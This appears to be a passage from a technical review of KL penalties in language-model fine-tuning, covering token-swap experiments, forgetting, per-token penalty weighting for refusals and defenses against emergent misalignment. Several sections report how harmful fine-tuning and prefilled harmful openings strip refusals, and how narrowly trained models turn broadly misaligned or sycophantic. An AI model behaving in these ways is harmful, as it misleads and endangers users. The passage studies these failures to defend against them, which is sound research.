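On AIME 2024, an average of 38 tokens per response from SimpleRL were enough to triple the base model's accuracy, and an average of 29 tokens from the base model removed SimpleRL's gain. These counts exclude swaps in which both models picked the same token. The inserted base tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. When the team capped the number of swaps and let the model receiving them finish the response alone, accuracy changed gradually as the cap rose, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect.

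Part of this result follows from the design. With a threshold of zero, the trained model would choose every token at which the two models differ, so the mixture would be identical to the trained model. The finding is how few tokens were enough. Meng and colleagues prove that when the threshold is measured in KL, the mixture's total KL from the trained model is at most the threshold times the number of tokens left unchanged. For a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such tokens, the bound is 27 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy.

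Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar test on four pairs of base and trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model always chose its most likely token, and the two models in a pair disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at every disagreement reproduced its accuracy exactly, which is guaranteed because the result is the response the trained model would have written. Random alternatives at the same positions did no better than the base model.

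Akgül and colleagues also ran a test that is more informative because its outcome wasn't fixed in advance. They inserted the trained model's choice wherever the base model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed. They left disagreements at more confident positions uncorrected. The rule applied to 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. Accuracy matched the trained model's in one pair of base and trained models, came close in another and rose substantially in the other two. In these models, much of the gain came from choices at uncertain positions.

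### Uncertainty and change

The exact theory predicts that fine-tuning changes the policy where the reference model is uncertain and the choice of token affects the reward. Akgül and colleagues found that the base model's entropy was 7.6 to 12.6 times as high where the base and fine-tuned models disagreed as where they agreed. Meng and colleagues found that the base model was confident at most of the unchanged positions but uncertain at some. The theory allows for these uncertain positions because it predicts no change where the possible wordings are equally good.

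The link between entropy and change is weak evidence for the theory by itself, because almost any disturbance to a model would produce it. Suppose training shifted the log-odds of one token over another by 0.5 at every position, for no useful reason. The KL would be 0.03 nats where the two tokens had been equally likely, but less than 0.002 where one had a probability of 99%. A small shift can also change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, but not when one is far ahead. The swapping experiments are better evidence because they measure the effect on the answer.

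*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tested the importance of uncertain tokens by applying DAPO's reward gradient only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and comparing the results with training on all tokens. It concludes that the high-entropy tokens produced most of the improvement in reasoning, and that the rest contributed little or even hindered it, particularly in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can therefore work well when it acts directly on only a minority of tokens, even without a reference penalty.

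### The same pattern without a penalty

DAPO had no KL penalty, yet more than 83% of its token distributions barely changed. Finding that only a small share of distributions changed is therefore not evidence that a KL penalty worked.

Comparing DAPO with SimpleRL doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty either. DAPO sometimes overrode confident predictions, while SimpleRL's changes were mostly at uncertain positions. A KL penalty could cause this difference, but the two models also differed in their clipping limits and in how much they improved.

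In their only comparison on the same data, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, changing only the upper clipping limit (1.28 or 1.2) and using no KL penalty. With the tighter limit, fewer positions changed, and the base model had more often been uncertain at those positions. The largest changes, however, were larger than with the looser limit. Tighter clipping can therefore produce much of the contrast between DAPO and SimpleRL without a reference penalty, because a limit on the probability ratio restricts unlikely tokens most.

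Sampling from the current policy has a similar effect. Consider two possible tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, whose expected rewards differ by Δ. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

This formula depends on the same two quantities as the KL theory, the reference's uncertainty and the importance of the choice, but it contains no β. An unlikely token gets little reinforcement because the policy seldom samples it. One small gradient step adds about 16,000 times as much KL at a 50–50 choice as at a 99–1 choice that matters equally. The contrast weakens over a long run because, without a penalty, a useful token can eventually become certain. Shared weights and optimizer details also alter the pattern.

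Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under idealized conditions with pass-or-fail rewards, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL from the starting model. If the optimizer can represent any distribution, this policy is the starting model restricted to passing answers, which Dymetman derived as the limit when the KL penalty shrinks to zero. A trained model can therefore resemble the KL optimum even if its objective contained no KL term. The proof assumes a convex family of policies, which neural networks generally don't form, so the result explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a particular run will follow it.

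Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce fixed example responses, changed many more positions than DAPO did. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Divergence was higher throughout the response, and the model more often favored tokens to which the base model gave low probability. Neither method used a KL penalty, so its absence can't explain the difference. But the supervised examples came from another model with its own style, so the two runs differed in data as well as training method. The supervised model's changes were also more concentrated at uncertain positions than DAPO's, which is further evidence that the link between entropy and change isn't specific to KL penalties or reinforcement learning.

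The reward can also directly push change toward particular tokens. In Ye and colleagues' majority-vote training, KL rose sharply at the answer tokens, but it stayed low when they blocked the reward gradient from reaching those tokens.

To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data with several values of β and compare the per-token KLs. No published experiment seems to do this and also use token swaps to test which changes matter.

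### Does the penalty prevent forgetting?

Measurements on mathematics problems give little evidence of whether a model keeps its other abilities. Studies of *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task, test this directly, and several include runs with and without a KL penalty.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then tested each model on the other tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety datasets. The table shows the results for two of the models in percentage points, with improvements shown as negative losses.

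| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
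| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues then compared GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar except in the Llama models trained on instructions. They attribute GRPO's low forgetting mainly to *on-policy* data, meaning responses that the current model writes during training. Supervised training on correct responses from the initial model still caused much more forgetting than GRPO. Generating new responses at the start of each epoch removed most or all of that forgetting without any reinforcement learning.

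Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with dozens of runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, none of which used an explicit KL penalty. Two methods that trained on the model's own samples preserved old abilities better than two that trained on fixed data. Learning from wrong answers as well made little difference. KL from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language-model runs and 96% in a small image classifier.

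The team also used the image classifier to test more directly whether KL itself matters. Many labelings were fully correct on the new task, so the team could calculate the one with the lowest KL from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In that experiment, staying close to the original model reduced forgetting, and on-policy sampling was one way to stay close. However, Chen and colleagues report that the relation between KL and forgetting doesn't always hold in their own runs, so a low KL on the new task isn't a reliable sign that other abilities have survived.

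Other comparisons also find a small or inconsistent benefit from the KL penalty. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO did not lower final accuracy on a sequence of tasks, but training became unstable in the later stages. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured forgetting of 20.0 points with the penalty and 22.9 without it, with margins of four to five points. The paper's own method cut forgetting to 6.1 points without the penalty.

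Adding a KL penalty to supervised training doesn't reliably help either. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the lost abilities. One likely reason is that the penalty applied to tokens in the training examples, not to responses generated by the trained policy, so it didn't penalize the total KL.

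A reference penalty is also poorly suited to preserving what a model learns during training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied models that solved problems partway through training and later lost the ability. The reference is typically the base model, which may never have solved those problems, so staying near it doesn't preserve the solutions. The penalty reduced some of this forgetting but didn't consistently prevent collapse. Training again on earlier successful responses kept the run stable and led to less forgetting.

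Most of these experiments used penalties too weak to show what a strong penalty could do. At β = 0.05, a reward of 1 offsets the penalty for 20 nats of KL divergence. GRPO's usual k3 loss also does little to keep rare behaviors rare. Average scores on ability tests can stay the same while a rare but dangerous behavior becomes more common.

### Setting the penalty by entropy

Some developers now vary the KL coefficient by token. *MGE-PO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, multiplies each token's penalty by

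$$w_t = 1 + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\bar H}\right),$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at that token and $\bar H$ is the average entropy over all tokens. The weight can't go below zero. A completely confident prediction gets a weight of 1.2, a token with four times the average entropy gets 0.4, and a token with six times the average gets no penalty at all.

The extra protection for confident predictions is modest. *MGE-PO* puts k3 in the loss, where a rare token with a reward of 1 would rise to a probability of about 75% at β = 0.25. Multiplying β by 1.2 lowers that to 70%. The reduction in the penalty at uncertain tokens can be much larger. The weights average about 1 over all tokens, but according to the paper, that average doesn't determine the strength of the penalty. If most of the KL is at uncertain tokens, the total penalty can fall well below its usual level. If all of it were at tokens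 with four times the average entropy, the penalty would be 40% of what a uniform coefficient would give.

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient only on low-entropy tokens. Accuracy on a set of coding problems was 26.6% with no penalty on these tokens, 29.4% with a coefficient of 0.001 and 26.2% with 0.005. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model repeated itself more. With the larger coefficient, the model stayed closer to the base model but learned more slowly. The paper also found that leaving low-entropy tokens out of training hurt learning, which conflicts with the conclusion of *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. A light penalty on low-entropy tokens seems useful for stability, but three settings on one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule.

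ReasonMaxxer, a method from Akgül and colleagues, trains on correct and incorrect responses from the base model. It applies the reward signal only to tokens where entropy is high and penalizes KL(base ‖ policy) only on the rest. Using 50 problems and about $4 of computing, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 49.6% for SimpleRL at an estimated $200. The reported tests cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the penalty preserved the model's behavior on other tasks.

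Some methods use criteria other than entropy to choose where to apply a penalty. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the reference penalty on tokens it classifies as essential to the reasoning and removes it from redundant ones once a response exceeds a length limit. KL-Cov, which *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) uses for comparison, penalizes only the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage (how much better than average a response scored). It penalizes KL from the previous policy, so it acts as a trust region on updates rather than a reference penalty.

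Weighting by entropy uses only half of the theory's condition for change, because entropy measures how uncertain the model is, not how much the choice matters. A model may be as uncertain between two synonyms as between a safe and an unsafe action, and *MGE-PO* would reduce the penalty equally in both cases.

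## Experiments on refusals: weighting the penalty by token

Refusals are a good test case for weighting the penalty by token because researchers know more about which tokens produce them than they do for any other safety behavior. A chat model that refuses harmful requests often refuses fewer of them after further fine-tuning, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Most experiments on preventing this use supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, so they provide only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

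### Safety training mostly changes the opening

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base models. For each of 330 harmful requests, it gave both models a harmful answer and computed KL(aligned ‖ base) at every token. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

The aligned models' refusals also open in very similar ways. On the same requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. When the researchers made the base Llama model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

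The exact theory helps explain this concentration. Once a response has begun with a refusal, the base model usually continues safely, so changing the later tokens gains little. Behavior after a harmful opening matters, but a policy that almost never writes such an opening gets almost no reward for recovering from one. Qi and colleagues explain shallow safety training similarly. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to supervised and preference training, where the gradients at late tokens are small because the base model already continues a refusal consistently.

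The KLs in this measurement don't add up to the total KL, because Qi and colleagues measured them on harmful answers that the aligned model would rarely write. They show that safety training changed the model little in states it seldom reaches, which becomes a problem when something else puts the model in such a state. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57% of the time when 40 tokens were.

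Further fine-tuning also changes the opening of a response most. Six gradient steps on a small set of harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its KL from the original chat model was highest at the early tokens. Harmless data raised the rate less, but most of the increase also came early in training. When Qi and colleagues trained the model to write database queries, the rate reached 13.6% after ten steps and only 14.9% after more than 600.

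They suggest that a mismatch in style is the cause. The chat model assigns high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples begin with the answer. Training the model to drop these openings produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may also disturb refusals.

### A coefficient for each position

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, a developer could hold those tokens in place and let the rest change. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that has its own coefficient $\beta_t$ at each position:

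$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the reference is the aligned model before fine-tuning. The paper derives this loss from a reinforcement learning objective that charges $\beta_t$ for each nat of KL at position $t$. (Mao and colleagues' CPPO also holds early tokens more tightly, but it limits each update, not the distance from a fixed reference.)

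The gradient shows how the objective limits drift. It is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token, multiplied by the weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}},$$

where $\rho_t$ is again the ratio of the token's current probability to its reference probability. At the start every ratio is 1, so every weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely, its weight falls, and it falls faster when $\beta_t$ is large. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was under the reference, these settings give weights of 0.48, 0.02 and 0.89. The weight never becomes negative, so the objective slows a token's rise but doesn't push it back down, as a KL penalty would.

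The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent. The summarization score measures word overlap with a model summary.

| Training data and measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | $\beta_t$ by position | 0.1 everywhere | 0.5 everywhere | 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples: harmful answers | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Summarization: harmful answers | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
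| Summarization: score | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| Mathematics: harmful answers | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

A weak coefficient at every position failed to protect refusals against harmful data, and a strong one nearly eliminated the model's ability to do mathematics. The middle setting, 0.5, did much better than either and came fairly close to weighting by position on these datasets. The gap was wider when the training data taught the model to obey unconditionally. In that case, 17.1% of answers were harmful with 0.5 at every position, compared with 8.1% with weighting by position.

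The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also mixes two changes. The constrained runs used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps, and the ordinary runs did not. A separate test in the paper's appendix shows how much this matters:

| Training data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
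| Summarization | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

When the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the constraint was essential and the warm-up made it much more effective. When it was fine-tuned on summarization, nearly all the benefit came from the warm-up, and the constraint alone had almost no effect. This fits the formula for the weight, which has no effect until the probabilities have moved, and the first few steps can do most of the damage. A developer who fine-tunes only on harmless data might therefore get most of the benefit from the warm-up alone.

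### Choosing tokens from the vocabulary

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, PACT, that selects tokens rather than positions. At each step of the aligned model's own responses to harmful requests, PACT subtracts the base model's probability for every token in the vocabulary from the aligned model's. It then averages these differences over steps and responses and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest averages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and the comma.

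To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers changed the tokens' scores as the base model wrote. Multiplying the odds of all 50 tokens by about 150 at every step cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Boosting these tokens is therefore enough to prevent almost all harmful answers, but the base model can usually avoid harmful answers without them.

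Wang and colleagues report that under a uniform KL penalty, the model loses its refusals if the penalty is too weak and can't learn the task if it is too strong. These failures match the two extremes in Qi and colleagues' results. PACT therefore applies the penalty only to the 50 tokens, and gives more weight to those with larger average differences. It puts the reference first in the KL, the reverse of the usual order in reinforcement learning.

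The weighting multiplies the reference's probabilities by the token weights, but not the trained model's. If the reference gives two safety tokens equal probability and one has three times the weight, the penalty is lowest when the trained model makes that token three times as likely as the other. The penalty therefore pushes the model toward the most typical refusal words, even if it hasn't drifted from the reference.

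The next table gives the results, as percentages, after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Harmful answers are measured on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model, task and measure | Before | Ordinary | Weighted by position | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics: accuracy | 56.6 | 81.7 | 56.0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics: harmful answers | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
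| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics: accuracy | 83.2 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics: harmful answers | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics: accuracy | 73.4 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics: harmful answers | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |

PACT kept far more refusals than the other methods in the table, with little loss of accuracy. On Llama, the rate of harmful answers ended lower than it started, perhaps because of the extra push toward refusal words. Qi and colleagues' method did much worse on these newer models than in its original tests. On Qwen, it prevented the improvement in mathematics and still left 80% of answers harmful.

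PACT's success seems to support penalizing a few selected tokens, but the paper's own breakdown points to something else. Wang and colleagues began with a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary and added PACT's parts one at a time, using the news task:

| Version | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
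| Weights added | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Reference corrected | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Correction reduced at later positions | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered harmful answers by only four points. By far the largest gain came from correcting the reference. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model predicts each token with the preceding harmful text in its context. A model with shallow safety training is likely to continue such text, so staying close to it preserves very little of its safety training. PACT corrects the reference by mixing in the predictions the reference makes without the user's request, mainly near the start of the response.

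No version in the breakdown combined the corrected reference with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so we don't know whether selecting tokens is necessary once the reference is better. Safety stayed fairly stable when the researchers raised the number of protected tokens from 50 to 1,600, which suggests that a very short list isn't essential. The whole-vocabulary penalty allowed the highest task accuracy in the table, so it was too weak at the strength tested, and a stronger one might have done better.

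### Safety training that works through reasoning

Protecting the opening of a response makes sense only if safety training made its changes there, and other kinds of training change other parts. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to assess in that thinking whether a request is harmful. They used GRPO with separate rewards for the safety assessment, harmless content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness.

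Sun and colleagues then measured KL(aligned ‖ base) by token position. It stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general prompts. A constraint on the first five tokens would leave most of this change unprotected. Their GRPO objective includes a uniform reference penalty, so these measurements agree with the theory that penalizing every nat of KL equally lets change concentrate where it raises the reward. But they also trained on general reasoning problems and removed the part of each safety update that conflicted with that training, which would by itself keep the KL on general prompts low.

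The average KL can be high at every position even if only one token changed in each response. Suppose each response contains one decision, where the KL is 3 nats, and the decision is equally likely to come at any of 300 positions. The average would then be 0.01 nats at every position. Whether the change is spread across the response or concentrated in one such decision, a fixed schedule of coefficients by position would miss most of it. If it is concentrated, a method that could detect the decision in each response might still protect it.

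*ShallowDefend* (2026) found a pattern between these extremes in models that assess a request before deciding how to respond. The KL between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. Training data can also increase the change at later tokens in ordinary chat models. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged curriculum increased the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20–100 from 3.3 to 9.0 nats.

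Qi and colleagues deepened the change by training on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. When given five tokens of a harmful answer to continue, the resulting model gave harmful content 2.8% of the time instead of 42%. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, it still gave harmful answers 55% of the time, compared with 89% for the original chat model. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether their safety training survives later fine-tuning, so it isn't clear that sustained change is more durable.

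The first token can matter in reasoning models too. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an internal signal associated with refusal dropped sharply at the first generated token. Making a 7-billion-parameter model begin its reasoning with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", reduced harmful answers from 49% to 20%, and in an 8-billion-parameter model the rate fell from 37% to 4%. These models hadn't received Sun and colleagues' training, so the two results are compatible. One token can steer a long chain of reasoning even if safety training has changed much of what follows.

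### Knowing the tokens in advance

To weight the penalty by token, a developer must know which tokens to protect, and this is unusually easy for refusals. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, picked the words "I", "cannot" and "can't" from common refusals and penalized changes in the model's raw scores for them at every position. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful data raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 62%, but penalizing changes in the score of "I" alone kept the rate at 0%. Bach and Tran caution that constraining tokens may not be enough for comprehensive safety.

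Even for refusals, an automatic search can choose the wrong tokens to penalize. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) teaches safety by applying a KL penalty to 50 tokens. The penalty pulls the model toward a version of itself whose internal activations have been shifted toward refusal. The search finds the tokens by comparing the two versions on sample responses. When the unshifted Llama-3-8B model wrote the samples, the search mostly picked paragraph breaks, and training on those tokens raised the rate of harmful answers on one test from 1% to 75%. The choice of tokens also depended on the length of the samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the search picked words such as "I" and "Sorry" when it looked at one token, and "illegal" and "harmful" when it looked at seven.

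Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because the policy can change wherever the penalty is lighter. Suppose complying with a harmful request earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0, and β is 0.25. If the reference policy opens with agreement 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy does so about 5% of the time. Raising β to 1 for the opening alone reduces this to 0.3%. But if the reference policy also has a 0.1% chance of complying after it opens with a refusal, the optimal policy complies in about 5% of such responses, because β is still 0.25 after the opening. Beyler and Bach's early-step penalty for image generators had the same limitation.

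Honesty and restraint are harder to tie to particular tokens. A false report may depend on one number, a missing "not" or an omitted sentence, any of which can occur anywhere in the text. An agent shows restraint by not issuing certain commands, so there may be no characteristic words to protect. No published study seems to have located the tokens behind either behavior as Qi and colleagues did for refusals, so this contrast is an inference. Penalizing KL on a separate set of prompts avoids having to name the tokens, but the developer then has to choose the prompts. A search like PACT's could compare honest and dishonest models, but its output would be harder to check than a list for refusals, where paragraph breaks are obviously wrong, because nobody knows what the right list for honesty would look like.

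## Experiments on broad misalignment: which prompts the penalty covers

Developers who can't list the tokens behind a behavior can still choose the prompts on which training computes the KL. The KL term covers only those prompts and the text that follows them, so the policy stays near the reference on other prompts only to the extent that the network generalizes from the ones covered.

### Prompts outside the objective

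The standard objective averages both reward and KL over the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, the policy's answers to medical questions don't affect the objective. If the policy stored separate probabilities for each prompt, training would leave its medical answers the same as the reference's. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change those answers, and a KL penalty computed on mathematics problems may or may not limit the change.

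The same is true of situations that arise partway through an episode. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on a memory-based learning system, notes that a KL constraint measured during training doesn't automatically control histories or tool calls that training never included.

To see why the choice of prompts matters, suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises the log-odds of bad advice by $g$ on every topic and by a further $n$ on medical questions. The reference policy gives bad advice 1% of the time on every topic, and training raises the medical total, $g+n$, to 6. Because $g$ and $n$ affect the training loss equally, gradient descent starting from zero raises each to 3.

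| KL penalty | $g$ | $n$ | Bad medical advice | Bad advice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 80% | 17% |
| On medical prompts, halving the total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 17% | 4% |
| On other prompts, holding $g$ at zero | 0 | 6 | 80% | 1% |

A penalty on the medical prompts depends only on the sum $g + n$, so it can shrink the total change but not alter how that change is split between $g$ and $n$. A penalty on other prompts depends only on $g$ and leaves $n$ free. Real networks can change in far more than two ways, but experiments show a similar contrast between the two penalties.

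### Penalizing the training prompts

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behavior that appears after developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples. In one case, a model that had learned to write insecure code suggested self-harm when a user asked an everyday lifestyle question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested ways to prevent broad misalignment during supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.1 and covered the training examples themselves. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, with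 one run per result.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment, but it also weakened the behavior that the examples taught. That behavior was giving bad medical advice, which stands in here for any unusual behavior that a customer might have a good reason to teach. The raw figures understate how much the penalty weakened it, because the grading didn't count incoherent answers as misaligned and the penalty made far fewer answers incoherent. Among coherent medical answers, the misaligned share fell from 76% to 37%.

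Changing the weight helped only on the code dataset. There, a weight of 0.03 cut general misalignment to 0.5% and left the rate of insecure code almost unchanged, at 50%. This is more selective than is possible in the two-number example, perhaps because a general shift also changes tokens unrelated to the security flaw, which adds KL without improving the fit to the examples. On the three advice datasets, the same weight left general misalignment at 10% to 18%, and a weight of 0.3 nearly eliminated both the general and the narrow behavior.

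Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks. In one, they redefined the arithmetic operators, for example by swapping addition and multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three redefined versions, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 0% to 1%, no better than before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalty did not lower accuracy.

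The objective as written doesn't explain such a complete failure. Suppose the reference gives the correct token a probability of one in a million. With a weight of 0.1 and the trained policy first in the KL, minimizing the objective still raises that probability to nearly 70%. The penalty may have slowed learning too much for one pass through the data, or the code may have scaled the two terms differently.

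On questions in Faroese, which the model couldn't answer before training, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. Each score comes from a single run, and the paper repeated runs on this task only for other methods. The contrast with arithmetic still makes sense, because redefined operators require the model to override predictions it is confident about, whereas Faroese probably leaves it uncertain.

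Kaczér and colleagues ran a smaller test with reinforcement learning, using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. They averaged the scores over three seeds, each tested on 100 problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| β = 0 | 90.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| β = 1.0 | 61.3% |

At β = 0.1, the loss was only three points. At β = 1, the model ended up worse than it started, and its average reward fell too. The optimal policy can't have a lower expected reward than the reference, so the drop in reward must come from the training process or from noise in the test.

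### Adding general prompts

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing ordinary chat examples into the training data. They selected these from a large set of harmless prompts and answers, choosing examples whose answers the aligned model predicted much better than several deliberately misaligned models did. They dropped refusals because these had made the trained model less coherent.

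They also tried random prompts from the same set, with answers written by the original model. This amounts to a KL penalty on general prompts, because the average loss on samples from the reference equals KL(reference‖policy) plus the reference's entropy, which training can't change. The next table compares these methods on the 32-billion-parameter model, again as percentages of misaligned answers from single runs.

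| Method | Legal: general | Legal: same domain | Medical: general | Medical: same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 31.3 | 35.4 | 64.3 |
| KL on the training examples | 5.8 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 37.7 |
| 5% selected chat examples | 4.0 | 27.2 | 7.9 | 59.2 |
| 20% selected chat examples | 0.3 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 58.8 |
| 5% the original model's answers | 3.8 | 29.6 | 11.4 | 62.7 |
| 20% the original model's answers | 0.2 | 25.3 | 2.3 | 62.0 |

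On medical data, a training mixture with 20% original-model answers reduced general misalignment about as much as the KL penalty on the training examples did. The model kept nearly all of the narrow behavior with this mixture, but lost about two fifths of it with the penalty. This is what the two-number example predicts for a penalty on other prompts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the direction and strength of the KL changed along with the prompts. At this size, the 5% mixtures also reduced misalignment from medical data less than the KL penalty did.

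Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, used an explicit KL penalty on separate prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect its general behavior. Mixing these examples into the training data didn't prevent broad misalignment unless they were weighted so heavily that the model learned the task less well. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better tradeoff than mixing and outperformed more complicated methods. The example answers didn't come from the model, so training on them taught it that dataset's patterns, while the KL penalty preserved the model's own distribution over answers.

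The protection didn't reach far beyond the prompts it covered. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, users proposed an answer, which was always right, and the assistant confirmed it. The model became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers even when it knew the right ones. Only examples that corrected users about divisors reduced sycophancy on divisor questions. Corrections about capital cities had little effect. Results varied a lot between runs.

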